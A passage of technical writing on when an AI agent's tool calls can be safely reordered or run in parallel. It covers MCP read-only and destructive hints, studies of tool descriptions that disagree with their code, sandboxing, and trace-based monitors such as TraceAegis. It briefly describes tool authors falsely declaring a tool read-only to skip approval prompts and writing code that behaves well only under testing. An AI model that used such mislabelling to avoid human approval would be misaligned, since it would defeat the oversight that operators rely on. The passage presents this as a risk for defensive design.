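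Suppose the scheduler treated a model's most likely footprints for the first five calls as upper bounds. It might correctly find all eight independent pairs. But if the model omitted the invitation, the scheduler would also wrongly accept `create_event` and `send_email` as a ninth independent pair, and nothing in the model's answer would distinguish that pair from the other eight.

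## When a tool's own declaration can be trusted

A tool's author knows more about its effects than a language model guessing from its name. But authors can be careless or dishonest, and MCP's designers argued over this before they settled on the hints. According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wrote that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but asked what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, who also took part in the review, wanted clients to ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title.

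As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint and requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) keeps this rule in the July revision. Each client decides which servers to trust, and most trust any server the user has installed.

### Why clients might use hints anyway

A company that runs its own servers can correct a false hint, so it has good reason to rely on the hints those servers send. A client should rely on a hint that a tool is harmless only if it trusts the server, but it can act on a warning even from an unknown server. If a tool is wrongly marked destructive, the only harm is an unnecessary prompt.

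The maintainers also suggest using hints as one input to a policy engine, software that applies the operator's rules to each call. A rule might block open-world tools once a session has read private data. A false hint does less harm if the engine checks it against other evidence.

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how much even imperfect hints could improve on current practice. They paired 269 tools that they had classed as destructive with 25 open-source applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the default settings don't require a person to approve the call. If every application asked for approval unless a tool's declaration marked it as read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. But users would also have to answer many more prompts for tools that looked destructive but weren't, with the share of pairs that require a response rising from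 32.5% to 82.6%.

The maintainers distinguish a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which something enforces. If a feature works only when an annotation is true, they want the guarantee to come from the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. By that standard, a scheduler needs a contract if it reorders calls because a tool claims to be read-only.

### How a declaration becomes false

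Some false declarations are plain mistakes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, found a tool that is described as giving local weather forecasts but looks up exchange rates. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports wrong parameter meanings in 3,449 of 10,831 servers and attributes such faults to a habit of writing the code first and the description last.

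A declaration can also be true at first and become false after an update. A server that supports change notifications should notify clients when its list of tools changes. But if a tool's author adds an effect to its code without updating its entry in the list, the list stays the same and clients get no notification.

Sometimes a tool's author and the client disagree about what counts as a write. In *Don't believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that looks up a user's profile and also updates the time of last access. They count the update as an undeclared side effect, but the tool's author may have considered it bookkeeping. Judgments of destructiveness also differ. Two people who checked the labels that language models had assigned in Yao and colleagues' study disagreed with the labels for 5 of the 56 tools they felt sure about. In all five cases, the people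 judged an action, such as renaming a project, to be reversible or harmless when the models had labeled it destructive.

A description can be accurate but incomplete. One tool in Shi, Zhang and colleagues' collection is described as saving generated code to a file, which it does, but it also makes the file executable. Short descriptions can easily leave out such effects. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,856 tools from 100 servers and found that 65% of the descriptions give only the tool's basic function.

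A tool's author may also lie in its declaration, since a tool declared read-only may avoid an approval prompt. From the outside, the lie can look just like a mistake, but testing is less likely to expose it because a dishonest author can write code that behaves well when tested.

### Descriptions compared with code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues measured how often descriptions and code disagree. They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python MCP servers in an existing collection that covers several marketplaces. Of these tools, 2,170 had no description, which left 17,030 to check. One likely reason for the missing descriptions is that the Python library takes a tool's description from the comment at the top of its function, which developers may omit.

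Their program, DCIChecker, first finds the function behind each tool and collects the project's own functions that it calls, up to three levels deep, along with calls that could have side effects, such as web requests and file deletions. It then gives the tool's description and this code to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice, asking once whether they are consistent and once whether they are inconsistent. If the answers disagree, it gives the model both arguments and asks for a decision.

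To validate the method, the researchers sampled 200 tools that DCIChecker had labelled consistent and 200 that it had labelled inconsistent. Two researchers judged each tool independently, and a third settled disagreements. They found eight false alarms and five missed mismatches. The table compares the full method with each prompt alone on these 400 tools, with precision and recall measured against the researchers' judgements.

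| Prompts used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it consistent?" only | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| "Is it inconsistent?" only | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with a third to settle disagreements | 96.0% | 97.5% |

The wording of the question mattered a great deal. Asked to confirm consistency, the model missed more than half of the mismatches.

The recall of 97.5% is probably too high for the whole collection, because half of the sample came from tools that DCIChecker had already flagged. Of the 200 sampled tools it had passed, five (2.5%) were inconsistent. It passed 15,123 tools, so at that rate it missed about 378 inconsistent ones. It reported 1,907, of which about 1,831 were real if 96% of its reports are correct. The estimated recall is then 83% (1,831 of 2,209), but because this rests on only five misses, anything from about 68% to 94% would fit the sample.

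The 1,907 reported mismatches make up 11.2% of the tools that DCIChecker examined. Adding the estimated misses and removing the false alarms brings the rate to about 13%. DCIChecker found at least one mismatch in 775 servers (35%).

Many of these mismatches would not make a footprint unsafe. In the most common kind, 35.4% of the total, the description covers more than the code does. If a tool is described as searching local and cloud files but searches only local ones, a footprint based on the description is too large but safe. An overstated description is dangerous when it concerns a safeguard. According to one description, the user must approve an order to a financial exchange, but the code submits the order directly.

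Undeclared side effects were the main problem in 24.8% of the mismatches, or about 2.8% of the tools examined. The 2.8% is only a rough guide to how often a footprint taken from a tool's description would miss a write. The category covers lasting changes to state, data sent elsewhere and heavy use of resources, so not every case is a missing write. Some tools in the other categories also make writes that their descriptions omit.

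Mismatches also cluster by server. The 8.3% of servers in the collection with three or more mismatches contained 60.3% of the total. A client that finds one false description should therefore rely less on the server's descriptions of its other tools.

Li and colleagues' earlier study compared the code of 10,240 servers with each project's documentation files and found substantial disagreement in about 13% of them. It used a language model and a measure of text similarity, and didn't report how accurate the method was. The results suggest that a client can't treat a server's popularity as evidence that its description is complete. Agreement was below 80% in 13.6% of the servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars and in 26 of the 105 (about 25%) with at least a thousand. This may be because popular servers have more features to document.

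### No direct test of the read-only hint

No published study appears to report how often a tool's `readOnlyHint: true` is wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues compared each tool's code with its name, arguments and prose description, but not with its hints. Trofimov and Novikov called no tools in their census, and they note that measuring the gap between declared and actual behaviour would require analysing the implementations.

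Yao and colleagues come closest. They sampled 1,000 repositories from the official registry and had two language models judge from the source code whether selected tools were destructive, and a third settle disagreements. The 5.4% of pairs that would remain unapproved involve destructive tools that are declared read-only or non-destructive and have no approval prompt of their own. Including destructive tools that the initial search for suspicious names and patterns missed raises the figure to at least 10.6%.

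These percentages combine two hints. They also measure what share of destructive tools claim to be safe, whereas a client that sees such a claim needs to know what share of those claims are false.

### When acting on a claim pays

Suppose a read-only claim is false with probability p. Acting on it gains g if it is true, for example by saving the user a prompt, and costs L if it is false. Acting on the claim pays on average when

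(1 − p)g > pL, which is the same as p < g/(g + L)

With g = 1 and L = 500, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%. If skipping a prompt saves five seconds, these illustrative numbers correspond to a false claim that takes about 42 minutes to repair. Acting on a claim that is true 99% of the time would still lose an average of 0.01 × 500 − 0.99 × 1 = 4.01 units per call.

A false claim to write needs no such threshold, because it costs the client at most g each time it waits or asks.

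Yao and colleagues' figures suggest that unchecked claims may not meet a threshold of 0.2%. In 40 repositories whose tools they listed in full, 319 of 1,519 tools (21%) were destructive. If 10.6% of destructive tools claim to be safe, then about 2.2% of all tools are destructive and claim to be safe. The share of read-only claims that are false, p, can't be lower than the share of all tools that falsely claim to be read-only. So p could be below 0.2% only if fewer than about one in eleven of these destructive tools made their false claim with the read-only hint, and the rest used the non-destructive one. This calculation is rough because the 21% is an unweighted count. The calculation also leaves out tools that write without being destructive.

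The threshold also depends on L, which the operator can often reduce. If a snapshot lets someone undo the damage in 100 seconds, L is 20 and the threshold rises to 1/21, or about 4.8%. A client might then reasonably accept a claim about a tool that edits local files but reject the same claim about a tool that can send money.

The rule works less well against dishonest authors. It treats p as a known rate, but someone who wants to cause harm will choose the tools and moments for which L is highest. A low error rate among honest authors is little help in estimating that risk.

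### Making a declaration binding

Some software checks the agent's calls against a tool's hints instead of checking the tool itself. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes a proxy that offers separate commands for reading, writing and destructive calls. In strict mode, the proxy blocks a call if the command the agent chose doesn't match the tool's hints. This can stop an agent that mistakes a deletion for a read, but a tool falsely labeled read-only passes the check.

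To bind the tool itself, an operator can combine several methods:

| Method | What happens to a false declaration | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Deny undeclared access | The call fails before it touches the resource | The operator must control everything the tool can reach |
| Review tools before a registry lists them | The registry rejects the tool or the author corrects it | Reviewers miss some mismatches |
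| Pin the version | An update can't make a true declaration false | A declaration that was false from the start stays false |
| Compare declarations with traces | An undeclared access exposes it | The harm may already have happened |
| Make the author liable | The author pays for the harm | Payment doesn't restore the lost state |

Denying undeclared access is the only one of these that gives the conflict test an upper bound on what a call can read and write. If a sandbox permits only the declared reads and writes, a client can schedule the call without judging the tool author's honesty. A call that fails halfway may still leave some declared writes behind, so the operator also needs a way to undo them.

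Shi, Zhang and colleagues recommend that registries check descriptions against code before publication and show users the result. They didn't test such a scheme, but in their validation about 2.5% of the tools that DCIChecker passed still had a mismatch, compared with an estimated 13% before the check. Most of the remaining mismatches probably wouldn't involve a false read-only claim.

A review applies only to the code the reviewers saw, so it is worth much more when clients also pin versions. A client can store a hash of the reviewed package and refuse to run anything else. The hash has to cover the libraries the package uses, since a change in one of them can add an effect. Pinning delays security fixes until someone reviews the new version. A client can't pin a remote service this way, because the provider can replace the code at any time. Only attestation could show the client which program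 is running. Storing a hash of the tool's description would detect a change in its wording but not in the tool's behaviour.

A single undeclared write in a trace can refute a tool's declaration, but supporting the declaration takes many clean runs. If n independent runs show no violation, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is approximately 3/n. Getting that limit down to 0.2% therefore takes about 1,500 runs, and they have to resemble the calls the agent will make later. Even then, the runs offer little protection against an author who can tell when someone is testing the tool.

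Liability for undeclared effects gives a tool's author a reason to look for them, but also a reason to declare the worst-case footprint, which is no use to a scheduler. Liability also requires someone to prove what the tool did, so it depends on traces or logs.

### Solana's account lists

Solana, a blockchain on which many computers jointly maintain a shared record, shows how an enforced declaration can work at scale. It keeps its state in *accounts*, which programs stored on the blockchain can change. Each transaction has to list every account that its programs will use and mark the ones they may write to. The computers that process transactions use these lists to decide what can run in parallel. They apply the conflict test from the beginning to these declared footprints, so two transactions can't run at the same time if one may write to an account that the other lists.

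The lists are reliable because the system enforces them. A program receives only the listed accounts. If it tries to change one marked read-only, the transaction fails and the system undoes its other changes, although the sender still pays a fee. A missing account therefore causes a visible failure, while an unnecessary write mark makes other transactions wait.

The sender writes the declaration for a single transaction, so it names exact accounts, whereas an MCP hint has to cover every call to a tool. Naming exact accounts is harder when the right one depends on the current state. The sender has to look it up before building the transaction, and may have to try again if the right account changes before the transaction runs. An agent's executor could work the same way by running a search first and declaring the call's footprint once it knows which event to change. Declaring a wildcard such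 as `event:*` instead avoids a second attempt but blocks more calls.

Solana can enforce its lists because its programs can't open files or contact outside services while they run, though they can read a few shared values, such as the clock, without listing an account for them. An operator can create similar conditions for some agent tools. Suppose the office assistant's company requires separate permissions for the calendar and the mailbox, and gives each call only the permissions that its declaration lists. If the declaration of `create_event` omits `mail:sent`, the calendar server can't send the invitation. The first test that checks for an invitation will fail, and the author will find the omission. But the event will stay in the calendar without an invitation unless the server also undoes the booking.

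The company can't do this for `enrich_contact`. It can block the request, but once it lets the request through, it can't control which of the provider's records the call reads or writes. The tool's read-only claim remains a hint that the company can't check.

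## Why unobservable external services must be assumed to conflict with everything

Even a perfect record of years of traffic between the office assistant's company and the provider of `enrich_contact` couldn't prove that `enrich_contact` is independent of any other call. The same is true of every service that a caller can observe only from outside.

### Two services with the same record

Write the record as a list of n requests q and responses r:

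H = (q₁, r₁), (q₂, r₂), …, (qₙ, rₙ)

Let a and b be the next two calls that the agent makes to the service. At least two kinds of service could have produced this record:

- A *fixed service* answers from data that no request changes. If the same request received different responses on different days, the provider's staff had edited the data in between. They make no edits while a and b run.
- A *storing service* behaves identically for the first n requests. After that, it saves each request and uses the saved requests to work out later responses, so b receives a different response if a came first.

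In the fixed service, a and b write nothing, so they are independent. In the storing service, a writes something that b reads, so they conflict. A method that has only the record H must return the same result for both services, and "independent" would be wrong for the storing service. If the method must never wrongly return "independent", it has to return that a and b may conflict.

The argument also covers calls to other tools. Let x be any resource, such as the company's calendar, and suppose the hidden service starts to read and change x after the nth request. The record H fits that service too. Since x could be anything, the only safe upper bounds for a call to the hidden service are

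R⁺ = U and W⁺ = U

where U is the set of all resources. This is the worst-case footprint.

A longer record doesn't help, because the service could change its behaviour after 10,000 requests as easily as after ten. Real providers do this whenever they install a new version. Judging the calls afterwards doesn't help either, because if a ran before b, the record contains only that order, and the response to b might have been different if b had run first. Edward Moore proved a related result for simple machines in 1956: for any experiment on a machine, a different machine would have given the same results.

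The proof assumes that the method must never be wrong and has no information about the service beyond the record. It doesn't show that a conflict is likely. Someone who accepts occasional errors, or who knows that the service cannot reach the calendar, can draw a less drastic conclusion.

### How compilers treat unknown functions

A compiler has the same problem when a program calls a function whose code is in another file or library. LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, applies the conflict test to pairs of function calls. When it can't rule out an access, it assumes the access happens.

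LLVM assumes that a function may read and write any memory unless a programmer adds a label that narrows this assumption. Popov (2022), in *[LangRef] Add memory attribute*, documented a label that can state, for example, that a function only reads memory, or only accesses memory that the caller passes to it.

A function's purpose is a poor guide to its effects. According to LLVM's documentation, `sin` and `cos` typically leave memory alone, but `acos`, another trigonometric function, changes a variable that holds error codes.

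Compilers can still do better than the worst case. Krogstie, Själander and colleagues (2025), in *PIP*, start from the view that an optimizing compiler can't tolerate missed effects, and that descriptions of outside functions are rarely available. Their analysis works out which parts of memory have *escaped*, meaning that outside code could have obtained their addresses. Memory escapes in four ways:

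- The program exports it under a name that other code can use.
- The program passes its address to an outside function.
- A function that outside code can call returns its address.
- Its address may be stored in memory that has already escaped.

Code outside the file under analysis may read or change anything in the file that has escaped, but nothing else in it. Doerfert (2019), in *Intrinsics InstrReadMem memory properties*, gives an example where a program fills two private arrays and then calls an unknown function. The function never receives the arrays' addresses, so it can't read them. If nothing else reads them either, the compiler can delete the code that fills them.

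This gives a useful bound even when the function's code is unknown. On a test set of 3,659 C files, Krogstie and colleagues' method gave an average of 40% fewer "may overlap" answers than LLVM's basic analysis alone.

An agent's operator can't copy this method directly, because it relies on a rule of the C language. The rule forbids a program from using a guessed address to access private memory, even if the guess is correct, so the compiler may assume this never happens. No similar rule protects a calendar from an external service, which may also have received access from someone other than the agent, such as an administrator who linked it to the company's calendar two years ago. To get a similar guarantee, the operator has to make resources unreachable and keep them that way.

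### What one opaque call costs

Suppose an agent has six mutually independent calls. It can make them in 6! = 720 orders, all with the same outcome. If the fourth call goes to a hidden service and has to count as conflicting with everything, the three calls before it must stay before it, and the two after it must stay after it. The number of orders falls to

3! × 2! = 12

In general, if the opaque call is the kth of n, (k − 1)! × (n − k)! orders remain. With six calls, an opaque call rules out the fewest orders when it comes first or last, leaving 5! = 120. If the fourth call is opaque, someone comparing transcripts can treat only 11 other orders as the same behaviour, instead of 719.

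The loss of time is smaller. If each call takes one second, six independent calls can finish in one second. If the fourth call is opaque, they take three seconds, because the first three run together, then the opaque call runs alone, then the last two run together. Running all six in sequence would take six seconds. If m calls are opaque and the others are independent of each other, the schedule has at most 2m + 1 levels. An agent that mostly works on local files therefore loses little time, but one whose tools are nearly all remote services may make almost every call alone.

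Assuming that an unobservable service conflicts with everything becomes a bigger problem when several agents share the same state. Lyu and colleagues point out that agents' tasks last from seconds to minutes, while a typical database transaction takes milliseconds. Under strict locking, an agent that called an unobservable service would need a lock on everything, so every other agent would have to wait until that agent finished its task, even while its model was generating text.

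Giving each agent its own copy of the state doesn't solve this. Lyu and colleagues note that many live systems, such as production databases, can't be copied for each agent and merged afterwards. A customer is even less able to copy and merge another company's database.

### The shortcut of treating services as separate

It is tempting to assume that services run by different companies share nothing. If D₁ and D₂ are the data that two services store, this shortcut makes two assumptions about calls to them:

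R₁ ∪ W₁ ⊆ D₁ and R₂ ∪ W₂ ⊆ D₂

D₁ ∩ D₂ = ∅

A shared back end makes D₁ and D₂ overlap. For example, a company might connect its customer records tool and its newsletter tool to the same contact database. If an agent updates Ana's address through one tool, the other returns the new address, even though the tools have different names, vendors and URLs.

A call can affect data outside the service through a *webhook*, a request that the service sends automatically to a registered address when something happens. If someone has registered a project tracker with the calendar service, creating an event may also add a task to the tracker. The registration belongs to the company's account, so it would not appear in either tool's description or source code. *Eventually Sound Points-To Analysis with Missing Code* (2017) addresses a similar problem inside a program. Its analysis first assumes that library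 functions with missing code never call back into the program, and then handles such callbacks separately.

Automatic notifications, such as the invitation that `create_event` sends, have the same effect and are much more familiar. If different companies ran the calendar and the mail service, the shortcut would wrongly classify `create_event` and `send_email` as independent.

People can also connect services that have no technical link. Ana might read the assistant's email and decline the meeting, which changes the calendar. Her reply is a separate action, so it isn't part of the footprint of `send_email`. But if a scheduler sends the email earlier, she may react before the assistant has finished using the calendar.

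A caller usually can't tell how many such links a service has. Trofimov and Novikov observe that booking a flight, which is a single operation for the caller, is a workflow of unknown depth on the provider's side. Each step may involve further companies.

In another example, parallel calls could cause harm even if the two services were completely separate. An agent has 1,500 euros for a trip and books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight. Both calls use up the budget, but it is part of the user's instructions, so neither service's footprint would include it.

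### Eight anomalies and four limits

Trofimov and Novikov use the trip as one of the examples that introduce a catalogue of eight ways calls to outside tools can leave the wrong result. Their model separates what happened in the world from what the runtime, the software that carries out the agent's calls, could observe.

| Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The runtime repeats a payment after losing the reply, and pays an invoice twice |
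| Missing committed effect | The runtime assumes that an unconfirmed payment succeeded, but it didn't |
| Orphaned compensation | The runtime issues a refund without knowing whether the payment happened |
| Uncompensated residue | The agent abandons a trip but can't get a refund for the flight |
| Premature externalization | An offer letter goes out, and then the manager refuses to approve the hire |
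| Contaminated speculation | Invitations name a meeting room, and then the agent cancels the reservation |
| Conflicting externalization | Two coding agents publish incompatible changes to the same file |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent then withdraws |

A scheduler that wrongly treats two calls as independent risks an anomaly called *conflicting externalization*. Two separate activities change the same resource in no fixed order, and the result may depend on which change arrives first. In the example, both agents start from the same version of the file and neither has seen the other's change. Trofimov and Novikov count this as an anomaly even if the service happens to apply the changes in a sensible order, because the runtime had no guarantee that it would. Their definition, like the indistinguishability argument, requires safety to be shown rather than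 assumed. With a hidden service, the runtime may not even detect that the two calls share a resource.

*Phantom compensation* limits how far an operator can rely on undoing mistakes. The agent can withdraw the offer, but it can't reverse what the supplier did in response. `enrich_contact` has the same problem. If the assistant looks up the wrong person, the company can ask the provider to delete the details, but not to recall copies the provider has already shared.

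Trofimov and Novikov derive four limits on what a runtime can guarantee if it can only call tools and read their replies:

1. If a reply is lost and the tool offers no reliable way to find out what happened, the runtime has no safe way to finish. Repeating the call may duplicate the effect, and assuming success may leave it missing. Reversing the call may undo something that never happened, while abandoning the task may leave an effect behind. The runtime can avoid these risks by waiting, but then the task may never end.
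2. If two irreversible effects conflict and nothing controls their order, no general method can repair the result. The runtime has to prevent the conflict, for example by holding back irreversible calls as CoAgent does.
3. Once an outsider has reacted to an effect, reversing the effect doesn't reverse the reaction. The runtime can only control who sees the effect beforehand.
4. A runtime can't make several irreversible effects on different tools happen all together or not at all. It may crash after the first, so the tools themselves have to support a joint commit.

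The paper presents these four limits as consequences of its definitions and leaves formal proofs to future work. The limits on lost replies and joint commits are probably the best supported, because they correspond to long-known problems in distributed systems. The argument about the worst-case footprint concerns what a caller can infer from a record and doesn't depend on any of the four limits, but they show why a caller that guesses wrong may not be able to recover.

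### Avoiding a completely serial schedule

The worst-case footprint forces an agent to make all its calls one at a time only if most of the calls go to hidden services and the operator accepts both premises of the proof. An operator can reject the premise that nothing is known about the service, or the premise that no error is tolerable, but rejecting either one requires some other assumption.

The provider could publish a contract that states what each call reads and writes. Kovalenko and Redchych could rely on such declarations in EffectWorld because they had built the office themselves. An operator using an outside provider has to assume that the contract is true, covers the provider's own suppliers and stays true after updates. Trofimov and Novikov recommend that contracts distinguish established properties from assumed or unknown ones. Their catalogue leaves out failures caused by a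 false contract.

Declaring at the resource that operations commute can allow them to be reordered even when their footprints overlap. For example, the owner of a contact database could declare that updates to different people's records commute. MCP's hints can't express such a declaration. It helps only if the caller knows which resource each call uses and every writer goes through the declared operations. It also has to include any conditions it depends on, such as a quota not having run out.

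Credentials can limit what a provider does to the company's own data. A *credential* is a token or password that a service checks before it carries out a request, and its *scope* is the set of actions that it permits. If a provider holds only a credential c with write permission for the set P(c), then its direct writes to the company's services satisfy

W_direct ⊆ P(c)

This assumes that the services check credentials correctly and that the provider has no other access. The bound doesn't cover the provider's own database or indirect effects. For example, a provider without a credential for the company's mail server can still send an email to a company inbox. If that email contains an invitation and the company's calendar adds invitations automatically, the email changes the calendar too. A read-only scope is therefore much weaker evidence than a sandbox that blocks every undeclared write.

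Network isolation is the closest equivalent to memory that hasn't escaped. If a file is on a machine that the provider can't reach, and nothing copies the file elsewhere, the provider can't read or change it. But an operator can't assume that agents are isolated this way. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares coding agents with operating systems, reports that the agents' shells can reach internal machines without any policy on outgoing traffic. It also reports that limits on file paths apply only in the tool that implements them, so a shell command can still reach the same files.

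The operator can also send all calls that may conflict through a *mediator*, a program that puts them in a definite order. This prevents conflicting externalization if everyone who changes the resource uses the same mediator. The company can arrange that for its own agents, but not for the provider's other customers. The mediator keeps the calls in order while the agent does work known to be unrelated, but it doesn't make the calls independent.

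The operator can accept a stated error rate and use evidence that falls short of proof, such as past traces or the fact that two companies appear unrelated. This assumes that future calls will resemble past ones. The risk of a mistake also grows with the number of pairs of calls the operator has to judge. Suppose an agent makes 50 calls, one of them to a hidden service, and each judgement that this call is independent of another has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one mistake could be as high as 49 × 0.1%, or 4.9%.

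### Independence learned from traces

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) shows what a method based on past traces might look like. To look for suspicious behaviour by agents, the system analyses records of normal runs and arranges the tools in levels, largely by how early each one appears. In one example, a clinic's agent helps a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, consulting the orthopaedics tool before the psychiatry tool in some runs and after it in others.

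TraceAegis treats two tools as interchangeable if they are on the same level and the traces contain them in both orders. Liu and colleagues describe such tools as independent, meaning that swapping them doesn't alter the outcome, but their definition doesn't involve comparing outcomes. Suppose the office assistant sometimes searches the calendar before booking an event and sometimes afterwards, to check the booking. Both orders would appear in the traces, so if the two tools were on the same level, TraceAegis would treat them as interchangeable, even though the search returns different results depending on the order.

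The method also lets new traces add pairs of interchangeable tools but not remove them. A scheduler would need to remove a pair after a single clear conflict, because that conflict shows the pair isn't independent in general.

These choices may do little harm in the task that Liu and colleagues designed TraceAegis for. In their clinic test with the model DeepSeek-V3, the system scored 0.965 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Without the levels, it scored 0.756. In a trial at a technology company, it detected 132 of 140 runs in which testers had altered the sequence of calls.

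The results show that the levels help to detect unusual behaviour, but not how often swapping two tools on the same level would change the outcome. In the clinic test, many of the tools only look up a department's checklist, so they would probably be safe to reorder anyway. Before using learned levels for scheduling, an operator would have to measure the error rate on pairs that include writes, by running each pair in both orders and comparing the results and final states.

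### `enrich_contact` among the six calls

If the company tolerates no errors and knows nothing about the provider, it must treat `enrich_contact` as conflicting with each of the assistant's other five calls. The schedule therefore keeps its four levels, with `enrich_contact` alone in the last. The first five calls can run in 20 orders with the same outcome, because only the search, the booking and the email have to stay in sequence. If `enrich_contact` were independent of all five, it could run at any point, and there would be 120 orders.

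The company can settle two of the five pairs through isolation, because `read_file` and `make test` use only local files. The `enrich_contact` call is independent of both if the provider can't reach the machine that holds those files, no syncing service copies them, and any part of the call that runs locally is in a sandbox without access to the project.

`find_events` writes nothing, so it can conflict with `enrich_contact` only if `enrich_contact` changes the calendar. The company can prevent that by giving the provider no credentials for the calendar, checking that nobody has linked the two services, and turning off the automatic addition of events from incoming mail.

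`create_event` and `send_email` are harder because both send a message to Ana. Her mail service might share contact details with the provider, so the message could change what `enrich_contact` returns. The company has no setting that rules this out, so it would need a contract that covers the provider's data sources, or it would have to accept some risk of error.

With isolation and credentials in place, the company knows that 11 of the 15 pairs are independent, up from eight. The number of safe orders rises from 20 to 30. But the schedule still has four levels, because `enrich_contact` comes after the email in the assistant's list and may conflict with it.

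If the assistant had issued the lookup before `create_event`, the lookup could have run in the first level alongside `read_file`, `make test` and `find_events`. The schedule would then have three levels, as it would with a full contract from the provider. The company could therefore get the same speed by instructing the model to look people up before it writes to them, as long as nobody needs the lookup to reflect the email.

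## Combining the sources of evidence

An operator often has several kinds of evidence about the same call. For `create_event`, there may be a declaration, the tool's source code and the calendar server's log. Each one narrows down what the footprint could be in a different way, and any of them may be wrong.

### Intersecting upper bounds and uniting lower bounds

Suppose several methods each give a valid upper bound on what a call reads. Everything the call reads is in all of these sets, so it is also in their intersection. Lower bounds work the other way: everything that a trace or log correctly records belongs to the footprint, so the operator can unite them. If A₁, …, Aₖ are upper bounds on the read set R and B₁, …, Bₘ are lower bounds, then

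B₁ ∪ … ∪ Bₘ ⊆ R ⊆ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₖ

The same rule applies separately to the write set W.

If one upper bound omits a real effect, the intersection omits it too, however good the other bounds are. If each of k bounds omits something with probability at most ε, the intersection omits something with probability at most kε. Three bounds that are each wrong 1% of the time could therefore give an intersection that is wrong 3% of the time. A doubtful bound is worth including only if it clears a pair of calls that better evidence doesn't. A language model's guess at a typical footprint isn't an upper bound, so it should be used only to add resources, never to remove them.

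The bounds also have to use the same names. Source-code analysis might give "network" as the upper bound for `create_event`, while the declaration gives `event:week10/*` and `mail:sent`. A program that compared these as strings would find no overlap and report that the call touches nothing. The program first has to replace "network" with everything the tool could reach over it, including the calendar and the mailbox. If it can't translate a bound with certainty, it should leave that bound out.

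When a lower bound contains something that an upper bound excludes, one of them is wrong. Usually the declaration has omitted an effect that the trace recorded, but the operator should first check that the traced event came from that call. If the declaration did omit an effect, the safest response is to discard the whole declaration, because its author may have overlooked others. A trace that stays within the declaration doesn't confirm anything about other runs.

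The combined bounds give one of three verdicts on a pair of calls:

- **Independent:** the upper bounds don't conflict.
- **Conflict:** the lower bounds conflict.
- **Undecided:** the upper bounds conflict, but the lower bounds don't.

### Scheduling before a call

A scheduler needs bounds that hold in every state in which the call might run:

1. Start with the worst-case footprint, so that a call without evidence conflicts with everything.
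2. Collect the upper bounds that the operator accepts, such as sandbox limits, a sound analysis of the source code and trusted declarations. Fill in the call's arguments, with a wildcard for any that are still unknown.
3. Compare these bounds with records of earlier runs, and drop any bound that the records refute.
4. Intersect the remaining bounds.
5. Add any effect that a person or a language model suspects, unless an enforced limit prevents it.
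6. Apply the conflict test to each pair. If the upper bounds don't conflict, the two calls can run in either order. Otherwise, keep them in the order in which the model issued them.

The scheduler has to keep the calls in both conflicting and undecided pairs in order. The distinction matters when deciding where to look for more evidence, which could show that the calls in an undecided pair can be safely reordered but can't remove a real conflict.

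### Judging a finished transcript

Someone comparing finished transcripts only needs to know what each call did on that occasion:

1. Collect the traces and server logs for each call in the transcript.
2. If a call's record is complete, use it as both the upper and the lower bound.
3. If the record is incomplete, use it as the lower bound and take the upper bound from the first five scheduling steps.
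4. Test the upper bounds of each pair. If they don't conflict, the calls are independent.
5. Otherwise, test the lower bounds. If they conflict, so do the calls. If they don't, the pair is undecided.

Keeping undecided pairs in order may make two equivalent transcripts look different, but it won't make different ones look equivalent.

### The fifteen pairs

The office assistant's six calls were `read_file` (1), `make test` (2), `find_events` (3), `create_event` (4), `send_email` (5) and `enrich_contact` (6). Suppose the company is judging the finished transcript. It has accurate hints for calls 1 and 3, correct declarations for calls 1, 3, 4 and 5, and logs from its calendar and mail servers. It also has a complete trace of `make test`, which shows only local files. For `enrich_contact`, it has only the provider's claim that the tool is read-only.

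| Evidence | Pairs | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints for calls 1 and 3 | 1–3 | Independent | Neither call writes |
| Declarations for calls 1, 3, 4 and 5 | 1–4, 1–5, 3–5 | Independent | The declared resources don't overlap |
| Trace of call 2 | 1–2, 2–3, 2–4, 2–5 | Independent | Call 2 wrote only build files, and the other calls wrote nothing that it read |
| Read-only claim for call 6 | 1–6, 3–6 | Independent, if the claim is true | Neither call writes |
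| Calendar and mail logs | 3–4, 4–5 | Conflict | Call 4 added an event to the week that call 3 searched, and calls 4 and 5 both added to the sent mailbox |
| Nothing sufficient | 2–6, 4–6, 5–6 | Undecided | Call 6 may have read something that the other call wrote |

The hints are enough to clear one pair. Adding the declarations raises the total to four, adding the trace raises it to eight, and trusting the provider's claim raises it to ten. The two conflict verdicts also depend on the logs. Declarations alone would leave both pairs undecided, because a declaration may list more state than a call reads or writes.

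Before the call, a scheduler would have no such trace, so it could treat only four pairs as independent. If a sandbox limited `make test` to the same local files, the total would rise to eight.

Accepting the read-only claim raises the number of safe orders only from 20 to 24, because `enrich_contact` still has to follow `make test`, `create_event` and `send_email`. The pair 2–6 stays undecided because `make test` writes build files, which a read-only tool could still read. Isolating the files from the provider, as described earlier, would settle that pair.

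### When the declaration omits the invitation

Suppose the declaration of `create_event` omits `mail:sent`, as in the earlier example. Intersecting the declaration with the source-code bound, which allows anything on the network, doesn't add `mail:sent` back. The scheduler therefore wrongly counts 4–5 as a ninth independent pair, before it considers the claim about `enrich_contact`.

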